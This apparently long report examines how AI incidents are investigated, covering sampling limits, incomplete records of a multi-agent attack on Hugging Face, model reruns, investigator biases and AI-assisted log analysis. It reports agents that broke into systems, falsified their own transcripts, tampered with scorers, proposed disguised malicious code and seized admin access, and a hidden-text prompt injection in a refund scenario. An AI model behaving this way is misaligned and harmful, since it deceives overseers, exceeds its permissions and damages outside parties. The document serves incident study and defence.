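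This is much better evidence than the July review. The search found the four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring about its accuracy, although four is a small number and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. But any session the first scan missed never reached the second stage. METR may be able to check for missed sessions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* notes that METR can also access transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

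### What a random sample can rule out

Reading a random sample of sessions takes less work, but finding no incidents in it rules out less than one might expect. If Anthropic had drawn 1,000 of the 141,006 sessions at random, read each carefully, and found no incidents, the remaining 140,006 could still contain some.

Let *p* be the share of sessions that contain an incident. The chance that one randomly chosen session is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all 1,000 are clean is (1 − *p*)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

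(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.003, or 3 in 1,000.

If more than 0.3% of sessions contained an incident, more than 95% of samples of 1,000 sessions would include at least one. This is the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* when a sample of *n* sessions contains no incidents. Since 0.3% of the full set of 141,006 sessions is about 423, a sample of 1,000 with no incidents is compatible with as many as 423 sessions in which a model broke into something.

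Anthropic's review found six such sessions. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would have missed all six about 96% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, Anthropic would have had to read about 55,000 sessions, or 39% of the total. Random samples work well for common faults, such as a chatbot that gets one refund question in 20 wrong, but Anthropic was right to search everything it had for rare and serious events.

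The calculation also assumes that every session had the same chance of selection. If another 5,000 sessions were in a folder that the reviewers didn't know about, those sessions would have had no chance of selection. The reviewers would be equally likely to find no incidents in their sample whether none of those 5,000 sessions contained an incident or all of them did. Even if the reviewers read all 141,006 sessions in the pool and found no incidents, they still wouldn't know whether there were any in the folder.

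Investigators also can't safely assume that the sessions in the folder resemble the whole pool, because sessions usually go missing for a reason. The missing ones may be older, or another team may have run them on unusual equipment. Any of these differences could also make an incident more likely.

Investigators looking for a missing set of records should start from a different kind of record, preferably one that the same mistake would not have affected. Anthropic could compare its list of sessions with its suppliers' bills, or with network logs of outgoing connections. The retailer could take 50 customers who wrote in about refunds after using the chatbot and check that the archive contains each of their conversations. If five are missing, the investigator knows the archive is incomplete before she reads any transcripts.

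### The records of the Hugging Face attack

A check of this kind changed the METR and Redwood Research team's investigation. On their first visit to OpenAI, at the end of July, they started with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the agents' message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full copy of the board. The board had 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which came to over 70,000 separate messages and files. This material arrived late on the last day, and Wijk and colleagues wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

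On the second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could match only three of these to an agent in its roughly 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

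OpenAI invited them back a third time and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing their total to about 1,300. When they repeated the test, they found the exact action that had produced 93 of the 100 messages and could link another six to a likely author. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the records covered a little over 90% of the board's activity.

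After the second visit, the team was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With the fuller set of records, it could see which agents had written and read each message, and could reconstruct projects involving hundreds of agents. It also discovered that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the team had published after the second visit, its report would have missed one of the main findings, even if it had been honest about the gaps.

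The findings depended on how OpenAI chose the transcripts as well as how many it had. It found the first 285 by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps". This helped to reconstruct the break-in but was a poor way to learn how agents typically behaved, because agents that had stayed out of the attack were less likely to be included. OpenAI found the later transcripts by searching for the board's location, which brought in the board's users whether or not they had attacked anyone. The team could then estimate that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board had joined the attack.

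Even that figure is easy to misuse, because most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never found the board. The roughly 700 attackers would be only 3.5% of 20,000 agents. Neither figure is simply the rate at which the model attacks. The higher one better shows what agents did once they were in contact with one another, and the lower one better shows how often a test like this led an agent to attack.

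Agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the team found were small tests and obvious once someone looked. The team reasoned that if agents had gone on to falsify records on a large scale, it would probably have seen some intermediate attempts, and it saw none. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out falsification good enough to leave no trace, so the team could not conclude that the other 93% of transcripts were accurate throughout.

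The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. The investigators could not rule out that agents changed the copy in an important way, but they think it unlikely because every deletion attempt they saw had failed and agents had little reason to try. A company can avoid much of this doubt by sending a second copy of each log entry, as the event happens, to a machine that the agents cannot reach.

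The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock and estimated the times in between. The estimates were accurate in most of the 20 cases they checked against exact times retrieved by OpenAI. They were good enough for an hourly chronology but less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first, which an investigator needs to know before concluding that one influenced the other. At least three agents seem to have falsified a record before the agent whose method became popular, but the team acknowledges that inaccurate times could have produced this impression.

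The records also don't show why the attack ended. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what. They therefore can't say whether the agents would have achieved their goal if they had kept running.

Finally, the messages were cryptic. Many mentioned "PHASEONE", which the team at first took to be a stage in some larger project. The team had the messages for two weeks but lacked the surrounding transcripts that explained them. On its third visit, it learned that PHASEONE was an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to other agents. This suggested that a few agents were doing much of the organising, rather than a group following a shared plan. A company trying to prevent a repeat would look for different warning signs in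 each case.

### Running the model again

The investigators could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI, which never intended to release the model, had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5% or so.

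Because OpenAI had locked the research model away after it attacked another company, Wijk and colleagues could report the reasons that agents wrote down, but could not test whether those reasons had driven the behaviour. For example, they could not remove the impossible tasks and see whether the model still looked for ways to cheat. They also could not measure how much the agents had gained by working together, which would have required setting a single agent the same problems. Locking the model away was a reasonable precaution, but OpenAI could have kept a copy running for investigators in a sealed environment, and the answers would probably have been worth the effort.

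Anthropic reran its models and changed its account as a result. In July it had reported that an internal research model stopped its attack on realising that the target was real. This was the newest of the three models involved, and Anthropic cautiously noted that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. For its September analysis, it restarted the model from various points in the transcript. The model carried on attacking in most of these reruns, and Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been lucky. A transcript records only one of the many things a model might have done, so an investigator who cannot rerun the model may wrongly conclude from a single good run that it is safe.

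Investigators can also test a suspected cause by editing a transcript before restarting the model. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, while repeatedly writing that the internet around it was simulated. If that belief caused the upload, evidence against it should have changed the model's behaviour. When Anthropic added signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to write that they might be real, but its behaviour hardly changed. A plain statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the same software.

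These experiments undermined Anthropic's first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matched what their developer intended). By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it was blaming both operational security and the models' behaviour.

Reruns have weaknesses of their own. A model restarted halfway through may continue a harmful course mainly because the transcript already contains one. Another model has to simulate the outside systems, and its responses may be unrealistic. Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise from the beginning, and the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true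 this time. The experiment can't show what they would do if they believed this wrongly, and nobody can responsibly repeat it on the real internet.

### Faults that come and go, and conversations engineers could not read

Ordinary software faults can also be hard to reproduce. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a period in August and early September 2025 when Claude's answers became noticeably worse for some users. Anthropic eventually found three overlapping faults. One sent requests to the wrong type of server. Another occasionally inserted stray characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. The third, a bug in a compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions), sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

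The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models it may have affected, but reversed the change there anyway. This was sensible, because undoing the change had little downside and waiting for proof could have left users with bad answers for longer.

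The averages were also misleading, because the routing fault affected users unevenly. It at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour, but about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so a few people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's own tests didn't resolve the contradiction, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

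Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protected users' privacy, but it also kept engineers from the failed conversations they needed to identify and reproduce the faults.

Anthropic does not estimate how much delay this caused, and privacy was only one of several obstacles. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, but staff did not immediately connect the two. They might have seen the connection without reading any private messages by comparing a dated list of recent changes with a daily count of complaints.

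Engineers therefore should not be able to read everything. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers. A company can ask people who complain for permission to read the conversation they complained about. It can also store technical details, such as which server and model version handled each request, separately from the text. Those details alone would probably have exposed the routing fault, but they would have been less useful for finding the stray characters, which somebody had to see. The retailer's investigator needs the customer's question, the chatbot's answer and the version of the policy, but not the customer's name and address.

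### Causes inferred from press reports

People outside a company usually have none of the records in the table above. The AI Incident Database consists largely of news articles and other public reports, whose authors seldom know the technical causes of the incidents they describe. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to infer the causes from such reports.

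The method has three steps. An annotator first records the system's purpose, which is nearly always clear from the articles. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose and uses them, along with expert knowledge, to infer how the system worked. Finally, the annotator infers from this information what technical failure could have caused the harm. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential" and attaches the passages that support it.

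Suppose a newspaper runs a short article about the coat. An annotator could be sure that the system was for customer service and fairly sure that it used a language model. Possible causes might include out-of-date information and the tendency of language models to invent plausible answers. The actual cause was out-of-date information, but the annotator could not determine that from the article. The article also probably would not mention the support worker's unread message.

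When Pittaras and McGregor published, annotators had covered 41 incidents, about 12% of the database, and had listed an average of 3.78 technical causes for each. Just over 51% of all labels were only "potential", even though the total includes the labels for purpose, which are easy to assign. If the annotators were certain of every purpose, only about 39% of the remaining labels were "known". Many of the listed causes are therefore best read as candidates for an investigator to check.

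Counting causes across many incidents also risks circular reasoning. If annotators blame biased training data for the first few failures of translation systems, they will have that precedent in front of them when they reach the next one, so the total may partly reflect their early guesses. Press coverage adds another bias, because newspapers are more likely to report a strange or dramatic failure than a dull one.

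Later work has not removed these limits, and none of the classification schemes that Sidhu and colleagues reviewed covers the whole database. The database is still useful at the start of an investigation. The retailer's investigator could search it for other chatbots that misstated a company's policy, and might find a possible cause that she hadn't considered. She would then have to check that cause against the retailer's own records, if the retailer has kept them.

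## How investigators' expectations shape what they find

Even if the retailer had kept every conversation and every version of its returns policy, two careful people could read those records and blame different things. The manager who chose the chatbot might conclude that its supplier had sold her an unreliable model. She might favor that conclusion because it protects her. Or she could be making an honest mistake, because she has seen language models invent facts before, expects that it has happened again, and stops reading when she finds something that fits.

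An outsider who sees only her report can't tell whether a selfish motive or an expectation shaped it, but the difference affects the remedy. The retailer can remove the selfish motive by giving the case to someone else, but the expectation will remain if the new investigator shares it. In *Private Investigations of White-Collar Crime Suspicions* (2015), a study of 28 reports written mostly by auditing firms, the two problems arise at different stages. The client's instructions may steer investigators before they start, and investigators sometimes develop tunnel vision of their own during the work.

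Psychologists have names for the errors that matter most here.

| Error | What it is | Example in an AI investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hindsight bias | Judging an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it happened | An investigator who knows about the attack on Hugging Face reads the agents' messages from May as an obvious warning |
| Outcome bias | Judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person could have known | Two managers approve identical tests; one test goes wrong, and colleagues call only that manager reckless |
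| Confirmation bias | Looking for evidence that fits an existing belief, and reading unclear evidence as support | An engineer who suspects the latest model update searches only the transcripts recorded after it |
| Early stopping | Ending the search once a satisfying cause turns up | A responder traces an alert to a hacking test and doesn't ask whether the agents are still inside its limits |
| Self-serving attribution | Taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances | A team credits its training when an agent does well, and the user's vague request when it does badly |

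Self-serving attribution is hard to classify because people often do it sincerely. Anthropic at first described its models' break-ins as closer to an operational failure. Nothing suggests that bias led to this description, but it reflected better on the models, and a reader in July had no good way to rule bias out.

### Knowing how it ended

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students, in groups of about 20, a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four endings had been. Students who didn't know the ending put a British victory at about 34% on average. Those who had read that the British won put it at about 57%. In a further experiment, he asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't, but it still influenced their answers. So resolving to ignore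 the break-in isn't enough to protect an investigator from hindsight bias when she judges the on-call advice of 27 June.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied the related problem of how outcomes affect people's judgments of decisions. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions, such as performing a heart bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. They rated the same decision worse when the patient died than when the patient lived, although the doctor knew the same facts in both cases. People told Baron and Hershey that the outcome should not count, but it still affected their ratings. Gilad Feldman and colleagues have since replicated hindsight bias and outcome bias with hundreds of participants.

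A bad outcome still justifies looking harder at a decision, because the person who made it may have overlooked something. But it is a mistake to judge the decision worse before finding out. One check is to compare it with similar decisions that turned out well. OpenAI could collect 20 other alerts that its staff let pass without consequence and compare the reasoning in those cases with the reasoning on 27 June. If the reasoning was no better in those cases, the company has a general problem with how it handles alerts, and investigators who blame one person for one night would miss it.

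### Knowing something about the suspects

Those experiments used students rather than professional investigators. *Investigating Industrial Investigators* (MacLean, 2010) tested both students and professionals who investigate workplace accidents. That research led to a journal article, *Investigating Industrial Investigation* (MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay, 2013).

In her invented case, a worker is inflating a truck tyre when it explodes and injures a bystander. MacLean designed the evidence to implicate the worker and the tyre equally. Before seeing it, each participant read one safety report on the worker and one on the tyre. One of the two reports was neutral, and the other described a poor safety record. As a warm-up, participants also had to explain a different accident by blaming whichever had the poor record. They then read about the explosion and divided 100% of the cause between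 the worker, the tyre and anything else. Finally, they read two more pieces of evidence, one against each, and divided the cause again.

Among 153 students, those who had read about an unsafe worker initially attributed about 61% of the cause to the worker and 27% to the tyre. Those who had read about an unsafe tyre attributed 36% to the worker and 55% to the tyre. MacLean's discussion gives smaller gaps in the same direction. Both groups then rated both new pieces of evidence as mildly supporting their original view. This looks like confirmation bias, though a student who had already split the blame between worker and tyre could reasonably see both pieces of evidence as support.

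The 39 professionals responded differently. A bad report on the worker led them to blame him more than the tyre, as expected, but a bad report on the tyre did not lead them to blame the tyre more than the worker. MacLean suggests that they already leaned towards blaming people, and that this roughly cancelled out the bias from the tyre report. Psychologists call this leaning the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and underrate the situation. After the extra evidence, the professionals as a whole attributed 51% of the cause to the worker and 28% to the tyre.

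The sample was small, with only six professionals in one of the four groups. The result is also harder to interpret because the warm-up had participants practise arguing for a culprit as well as read about one. That combination is still realistic for AI companies, because a company that publishes a first explanation within days of an incident has committed itself in writing before the investigation is over.

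MacLean also surveyed 169 professional investigators. Most worked in organisations where managers, supervisors or safety staff investigate their own workplace, and 86% thought the best investigator was someone who already knew at least something about the people, equipment or job involved. When they described how this knowledge affected them, helpful effects outnumbered harmful ones by 91 to 22 for gathering evidence and 68 to 32 for interpreting it, but harmful effects outnumbered helpful ones by 39 to 12 for reaching a decision. It seems unlikely that knowledge would distort investigators' conclusions while improving all the work that led to them. MacLean suggests that investigators remember their wrong conclusions because another accident exposes them. They probably have no such memory of evidence they never looked for.

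### Does experience help?

*Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators* (MacLean and Dror, 2023) found that experienced investigators were more inclined than students to blame the worker. MacLean and Dror gave professionals and students the balanced tyre case, then combined the results with those of two earlier studies that had used it. Both groups favoured the worker as the cause, with a bias of 0.97 standard deviations among professionals and 0.32 among students. The professionals were also confident in their conclusions and believed they had been objective.

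A more charitable explanation is that experienced investigators may have learned that when a tyre explodes, the worker usually did contribute. Expectations based on real frequencies are useful, and a doctor who ignored how common each disease is would order many pointless tests. The experiment can show that the professionals went beyond the evidence in the file, but not that they were wrong about tyres in general.

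This defence is much weaker for AI incidents. Very few people have investigated enough of them to know what usually causes them, and models change so quickly that the causes that were common last year may not be common now. Someone with 20 years of experience in network intrusions has sound expectations about human attackers, but those expectations may not apply to 1,200 agents looking for a way to satisfy a scorer.

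### What the manual tells investigators to look for

An investigation manual can give an investigator expectations about an accident even if she has no opinion about anyone involved. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined what eight accident investigation manuals assumed about how accidents happen. All eight used what the paper calls complex linear models, in which several conditions combine and lead step by step to the accident. The manuals generally directed investigators towards people, technology, organisation and information.

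Lundberg and colleagues conclude that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions in its model of how accidents happen. These assumptions also affect what gets fixed, because the organisation typically fixes the causes that the report lists. If a cause fits no heading on the form, the investigator is unlikely to write it down, and then nobody has the job of fixing it.

A linear model handles events like the July attack badly. An investigator using one would ask which agent started the attack, then trace events forward from there. But agents read one another's messages, acted on them and wrote more, which drew in further agents. Each agent's behaviour was partly a cause and partly an effect of the others'. An investigator could correctly identify the first agent and still not explain why hundreds followed.

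Investigators rarely notice that they are using a model of how accidents happen, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). Experience doesn't necessarily correct the model. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that major accidents have not always discredited a theory of safety, because people can explain the accident afterwards in a way that fits the theory.

Lundberg and colleagues studied what the manuals contain, so their paper doesn't show how often good investigators ignore them. Still, a team can take the easy precaution of asking, before it chooses a method, what kind of cause that method would be unable to record.

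### One incident, three explanations

Professional training works rather like a manual. Suppose the retailer replaces its chatbot with an agent that can issue refunds. A customer sends an email with hidden white text on a white background, instructing the agent to send $900 to a different card. The agent does so. A supervisor, who has to approve every refund above $500, approves this one along with 150 others that afternoon.

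A member of the security team would probably say that the retailer had let text from strangers reach an agent that could move money. She would recommend a filter for incoming emails and tighter limits on what the agent can pay out.

An alignment researcher would be more interested in why the model obeyed a sentence in a customer's email as though the retailer had written it. Ezell and colleagues describe research on training models to give some sources of instructions priority over others, and the researcher would probably recommend more of it.

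A human factors specialist would start with the supervisor and ask whether her screen displayed the email or only the amount. This specialist has expectations too. Dekker (2017) contrasts an "old view", in which human error is the conclusion of an investigation, with a "new view", in which it is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. The new view is usually more productive, but an investigator who is certain that deeper trouble exists will probably find some, even if it contributed little.

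These sketches are guesses about three professions, and a company could test them by giving the same file to ten people from each. In this case all three explanations are correct, and each suggests a useful fix. Choosing between them by seniority or by vote would be a mistake when the team can run experiments. It can resend the email with the filter on, try it on a model with different training, and place a similar refund in the supervisor's queue. If the filter stops 95% of such emails and the supervisor catches 5%, the retailer has reason to spend money on the filter first.

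Ezell and colleagues accept that some causes fit more than one of their groups, and recommend filing each of these where it best helps people find a fix. This is good advice for a single investigation, but it makes it harder to count causes across hundreds of incidents because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, even reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

### How often two people choose the same label

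To find out how seriously investigators' expectations affect their findings, researchers have two people classify the same causes separately, then compare the results. For example, the two might each sort 100 causes into "human" and "technical".

| | Coder B: human | Coder B: technical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coder A: human | 60 | 10 |
| Coder A: technical | 10 | 20 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 causes. But some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because each coder labels 70 causes "human" and 30 "technical". If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "human" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and on "technical" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, or 58% in total.

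Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond luck the coders achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these coders were about halfway between the two. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is very common. If the coders had agreed on 75 human causes and only 5 technical ones, and their 20 disagreements had again split evenly, they would still have agreed on 80% of cases. But chance agreement would have been 74.5%, and kappa only about 0.22.

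Studies of HFACS, the four-level checklist of human and organisational causes, have reached different conclusions about its reliability. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reviewed the published tests and judged the system reliable overall, but Wiegmann and Shappell had devised it themselves. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested a version adapted for the Australian Defence Force and found worryingly low agreement between coders. Anyone who plans to count HFACS causes should therefore measure agreement among their own coders first.

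Raw agreement percentages can also vary a good deal within one project. Two people in MacLean's team independently classified the investigators' survey answers using detailed written rules, and they agreed on 72% to 94% of the answers, depending on the question. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

High agreement between coders doesn't make their labels correct. If both learned from the same manual, they may overlook the same things and still agree almost perfectly. Coders also usually work from a finished report, so even when they agree, they can't recover a cause that the investigator never found.

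### Remedies and the evidence for them

Revealing information in stages is the most direct protection against hindsight bias, since a person can't be influenced by an outcome she hasn't heard about. A colleague could give an analyst the 27 June alert as it first appeared, mixed with 20 routine alerts from other tests, and ask her which tests she would stop and why. She would learn what happened only after writing down her answers. It is hard to find analysts who haven't heard about a famous incident, but for most incidents a company could use staff from another department.

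There is fairly strong evidence that unnecessary background information affects experts' judgments. MacLean recounts a study in which five fingerprint experts re-examined prints they had earlier judged to match, this time believing that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification. Three now said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. Hamnett and Dror (2020), in *The effect of contextual information on decision-making in forensic toxicology*, found an effect of context among 58 participants, even though toxicology relies heavily on laboratory measurement. Engineers who investigate incidents therefore shouldn't assume that working from logs protects them from this bias.

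There is much less evidence that handling information carefully leads to better findings about causes. In *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, MacLean and Schael gave professionals and students biasing background information and then a witness statement. Some participants separated the witness's opinions from potential facts before judging the case, and others did so afterwards. Doing it first helped them recognise opinions, but it did not change which causes they blamed. All of them had already read the background information, so the study did not test the effect of withholding it.

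Another remedy is to write down rival explanations before reading the evidence. Half of MacLean's participants saw a slide show about tunnel vision that encouraged them to consider alternatives. It took only about a minute and a half, but it reduced the effect of the background information on the professionals. The students' results were mixed. After the extra evidence, those given a bad report on the worker divided the blame more evenly, but those given a bad report on the tyre overcorrected and blamed the worker more. Neither the professionals nor the students listed significantly more explanations after seeing the slide show, so it may have worked by making people cautious.

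More structured methods exist, but researchers have done little to test them. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, intelligence analysts draw up a table and mark whether each piece of evidence supports or contradicts each explanation. MacLean noted in 2010 that analysts had used the method for more than 30 years without anyone validating it. CSRA, a construction safety research group, offers interviewers a simpler tool, a list of questions that includes "Do I think I know what happened?"

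Writing down rival explanations is still worth the hour it takes, provided the investigator also records what each one predicts. In the Hugging Face case, one theory was that the agents only wanted to steal the answers. It predicted that they would lose interest once they could produce valid answers, but they carried on.

Double coding, in which two people classify the causes separately, is useful mainly for finding vague categories. If the security analyst and the alignment researcher keep disagreeing about which category hidden instructions belong in, the team should rewrite the definition. Double coding is less useful against a bias that both people share.

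Mixed teams should help with that problem because their members expect different things, but the members have to be willing to disagree. *Cognitive Bias in OHS Investigation* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2024) describes an experiment in which 40 professional investigators played the lead investigator of a fatal accident, with two officers reporting to them. The officers had equal years of investigative experience, but one came from industry and the other from public safety. Twenty-six participants preferred the industry officer's option and 14 preferred the public safety officer's. If the officers' backgrounds had made no difference and the options had been equally attractive, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 8% of the time, so the result is only suggestive.

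In an AI company, the machine-learning engineer will probably have the authority that the industry officer had. The human factors specialist may defer to the engineer on a question about staff because the engineer sounds sure about the model. The team that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger included astronauts, engineers and the physicist Richard Feynman, but RoSPA's *Accident and incident investigation* (2026) recounts that even this team was not immune to bias. As a simple precaution, each member can write her own list of causes before the team meets.

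None of these experiments let participants collect their own evidence. In *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*, Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) objected that earlier research on bias had given people a fixed set of facts, whereas real investigators must decide what to collect. MacLean let participants indicate what further information they wanted, but they couldn't get it. The effects might be larger in a real inquiry, because an investigator's early guess determines which records they request, or smaller, because a fact that contradicts the guess can turn up unexpectedly.

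### Biases that independence does not cure

The last remedy is review by someone who did not help build or run the system. It should work best against self-serving attribution, because the reviewer has no past decisions to defend. It also helps with confirmation bias that comes from defending an earlier public explanation, or from knowing that a particular model or colleague has caused trouble before.

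Independence helps much less with the rest. MacLean's participants were independent in the ordinary sense, since none of them had made the tyre or employed the worker. The students also had some reason to be accurate, because she had told them that correct conclusions would enter them in a draw for $100. The background still influenced them, and the professionals leaned towards blaming the worker.

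An outside reviewer usually learns how the incident ended before anything else about it, which leaves her fully exposed to hindsight and outcome bias. If she has only a week on site, she may be more likely than an employee to stop at the first satisfying cause. She also brings her profession's assumptions. METR and Redwood Research study dangerous behaviour in AI models, so their staff might see a coordinated plan in a cryptic message that an OpenAI engineer would see as clutter. The team's early belief that "PHASEONE" was a stage in a larger project may have been an example of this, or it may just have been the natural way to read the word. Either way, the investigators were already independent when they made the mistake.

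## Using AI models to analyse the evidence

The METR and Redwood team relied on an AI model for most of what it learned about the Hugging Face attack. Albergotti (2026) estimated in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that the transcripts alone contained about as much text as 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, three people reading for ten hours a day would need more than seven years to read them, and the team had six days on OpenAI's premises.

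Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They say that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, which is hard to dispute. But using Sol means that their findings depend partly on how well it read the evidence and how fairly it assessed agents much like itself.

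### How the investigators divided the work

OpenAI's filters for hacking-related requests got in the way at first, so the company let the team use Sol without them. It also raised the limit on how fast the team could use the model, from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. (A token is a word or part of one.)

The team's main method was the sweep, a search of every transcript for one kind of behaviour. For each section of a transcript, Sol listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening in them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent running on Sol then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, checked some of the transcripts for context, and wrote a report.

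The team ran twelve sweeps on the full set. One looked for agents attacking Hugging Face and produced the figure of roughly 700. Another found no agents that tried to warn a human, though between three and six briefly considered it.

Other jobs needed different methods.

| Job | How the team did it | How the team checked it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them | An analysis agent searched every transcript, trying new approaches when it failed | OpenAI repeated an early version with a larger sample |
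| Sort messages into types, such as questions and results | Text-matching rules, written largely by agents | The team read samples of what the rules caught and missed |
| Estimate when each action happened | A script, written by an agent, that worked from times the agents had seen | The team compared its estimates with known times |
| Group messages by project | Sol picked out and described important messages; a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted them | The team merged two categories that Terra kept confusing, but had no time to inspect what text Terra had received |

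The investigators also read many messages and passages from many transcripts themselves, though Sol had usually chosen the passages. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that they did their best to check the most important claims by hand and tried to make the agents present their evidence clearly enough for a person to follow. But the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team didn't have time to read much of the final output from three of the twelve sweeps.

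The analysis used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of the models), or roughly $300 a transcript. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR took no other payment. The credits cost much less than paying people for more than 20 person-years of reading, but few outside investigators could afford them without the company's help.

### Three ways a model can mislead an investigator

Suppose the clothing retailer asks a model to search 40,000 chatbot conversations for wrong promises about refunds, and the model leaves out the one about the coat. The model may have overlooked it. Or it may have found the promise of 60 days reasonable, because it was trained similarly to the chatbot and would have given the same answer. It may also have recognised the mistake and hidden it.

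The retailer gets the same incomplete list in each case, but each case needs a different remedy. A second search by the same model might well find a conversation that the first overlooked. It probably won't help if the model judges the promise acceptable, and a model that deliberately left something out can do so again.

### Ordinary unreliability

Plenty of evidence shows that Sol made ordinary mistakes. An agent drawing an early chart left out a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The sweep for falsified records found 96 affected transcripts but missed others, including the transcript of the agent that founded the message board.

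Small changes in a question could also change the answer substantially. The final sweep found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. Wijk and colleagues think the 20% figure is too low. They also believe a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

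*How good are slop-vestigators?* measured this kind of reliability on a different incident, in which OpenAI agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board. It took 38 findings from a report that human researchers had written about the wiki and gave twelve models the same logs. It then scored the models' reports on how many of the findings they contained and how well they summarised the story. With two hours to work, Sol scored 48.6% on average. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 51.5%.

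Those scores probably understate how much the models found, because each report was limited to 3,000 words. With a limit of 5,000 words, GPT-6 Astra's coverage of the findings rose by six percentage points. But the test was easier than a real investigation in one important way, because the models received a fixed set of logs. In the Hugging Face case, much of the progress came from people noticing that the records were incomplete and asking for more.

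Delegating the reading also has a subtler drawback. Sloan, in *digital pantograph*, points out that a model asked questions about some documents returns answers to those questions, whereas a person who reads the documents also comes away with new questions. For example, the team added the search for falsified transcripts only on the third visit, after following up an earlier sweep for deception. Nobody can say how many other useful sweeps the team would have thought of if it had been able to read more.

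### A shared outlook

Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In the clearest case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and gave the change an innocent-looking description. Sol did not plainly describe this as malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that Sol's write-up might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval "from the board", meaning the other agents on the message board.

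This leniency may have arisen because the models are related. Sol had taken part in the attack, and OpenAI describes the research model that did most of it as comparable in scale to Sol. But any model that has just read an agent's long and confident reasoning might accept its framing, whichever company trained it. The investigators could have separated the two explanations by giving the same passages to an unrelated model. If that model was just as lenient, the relationship between the models would not be the main problem.

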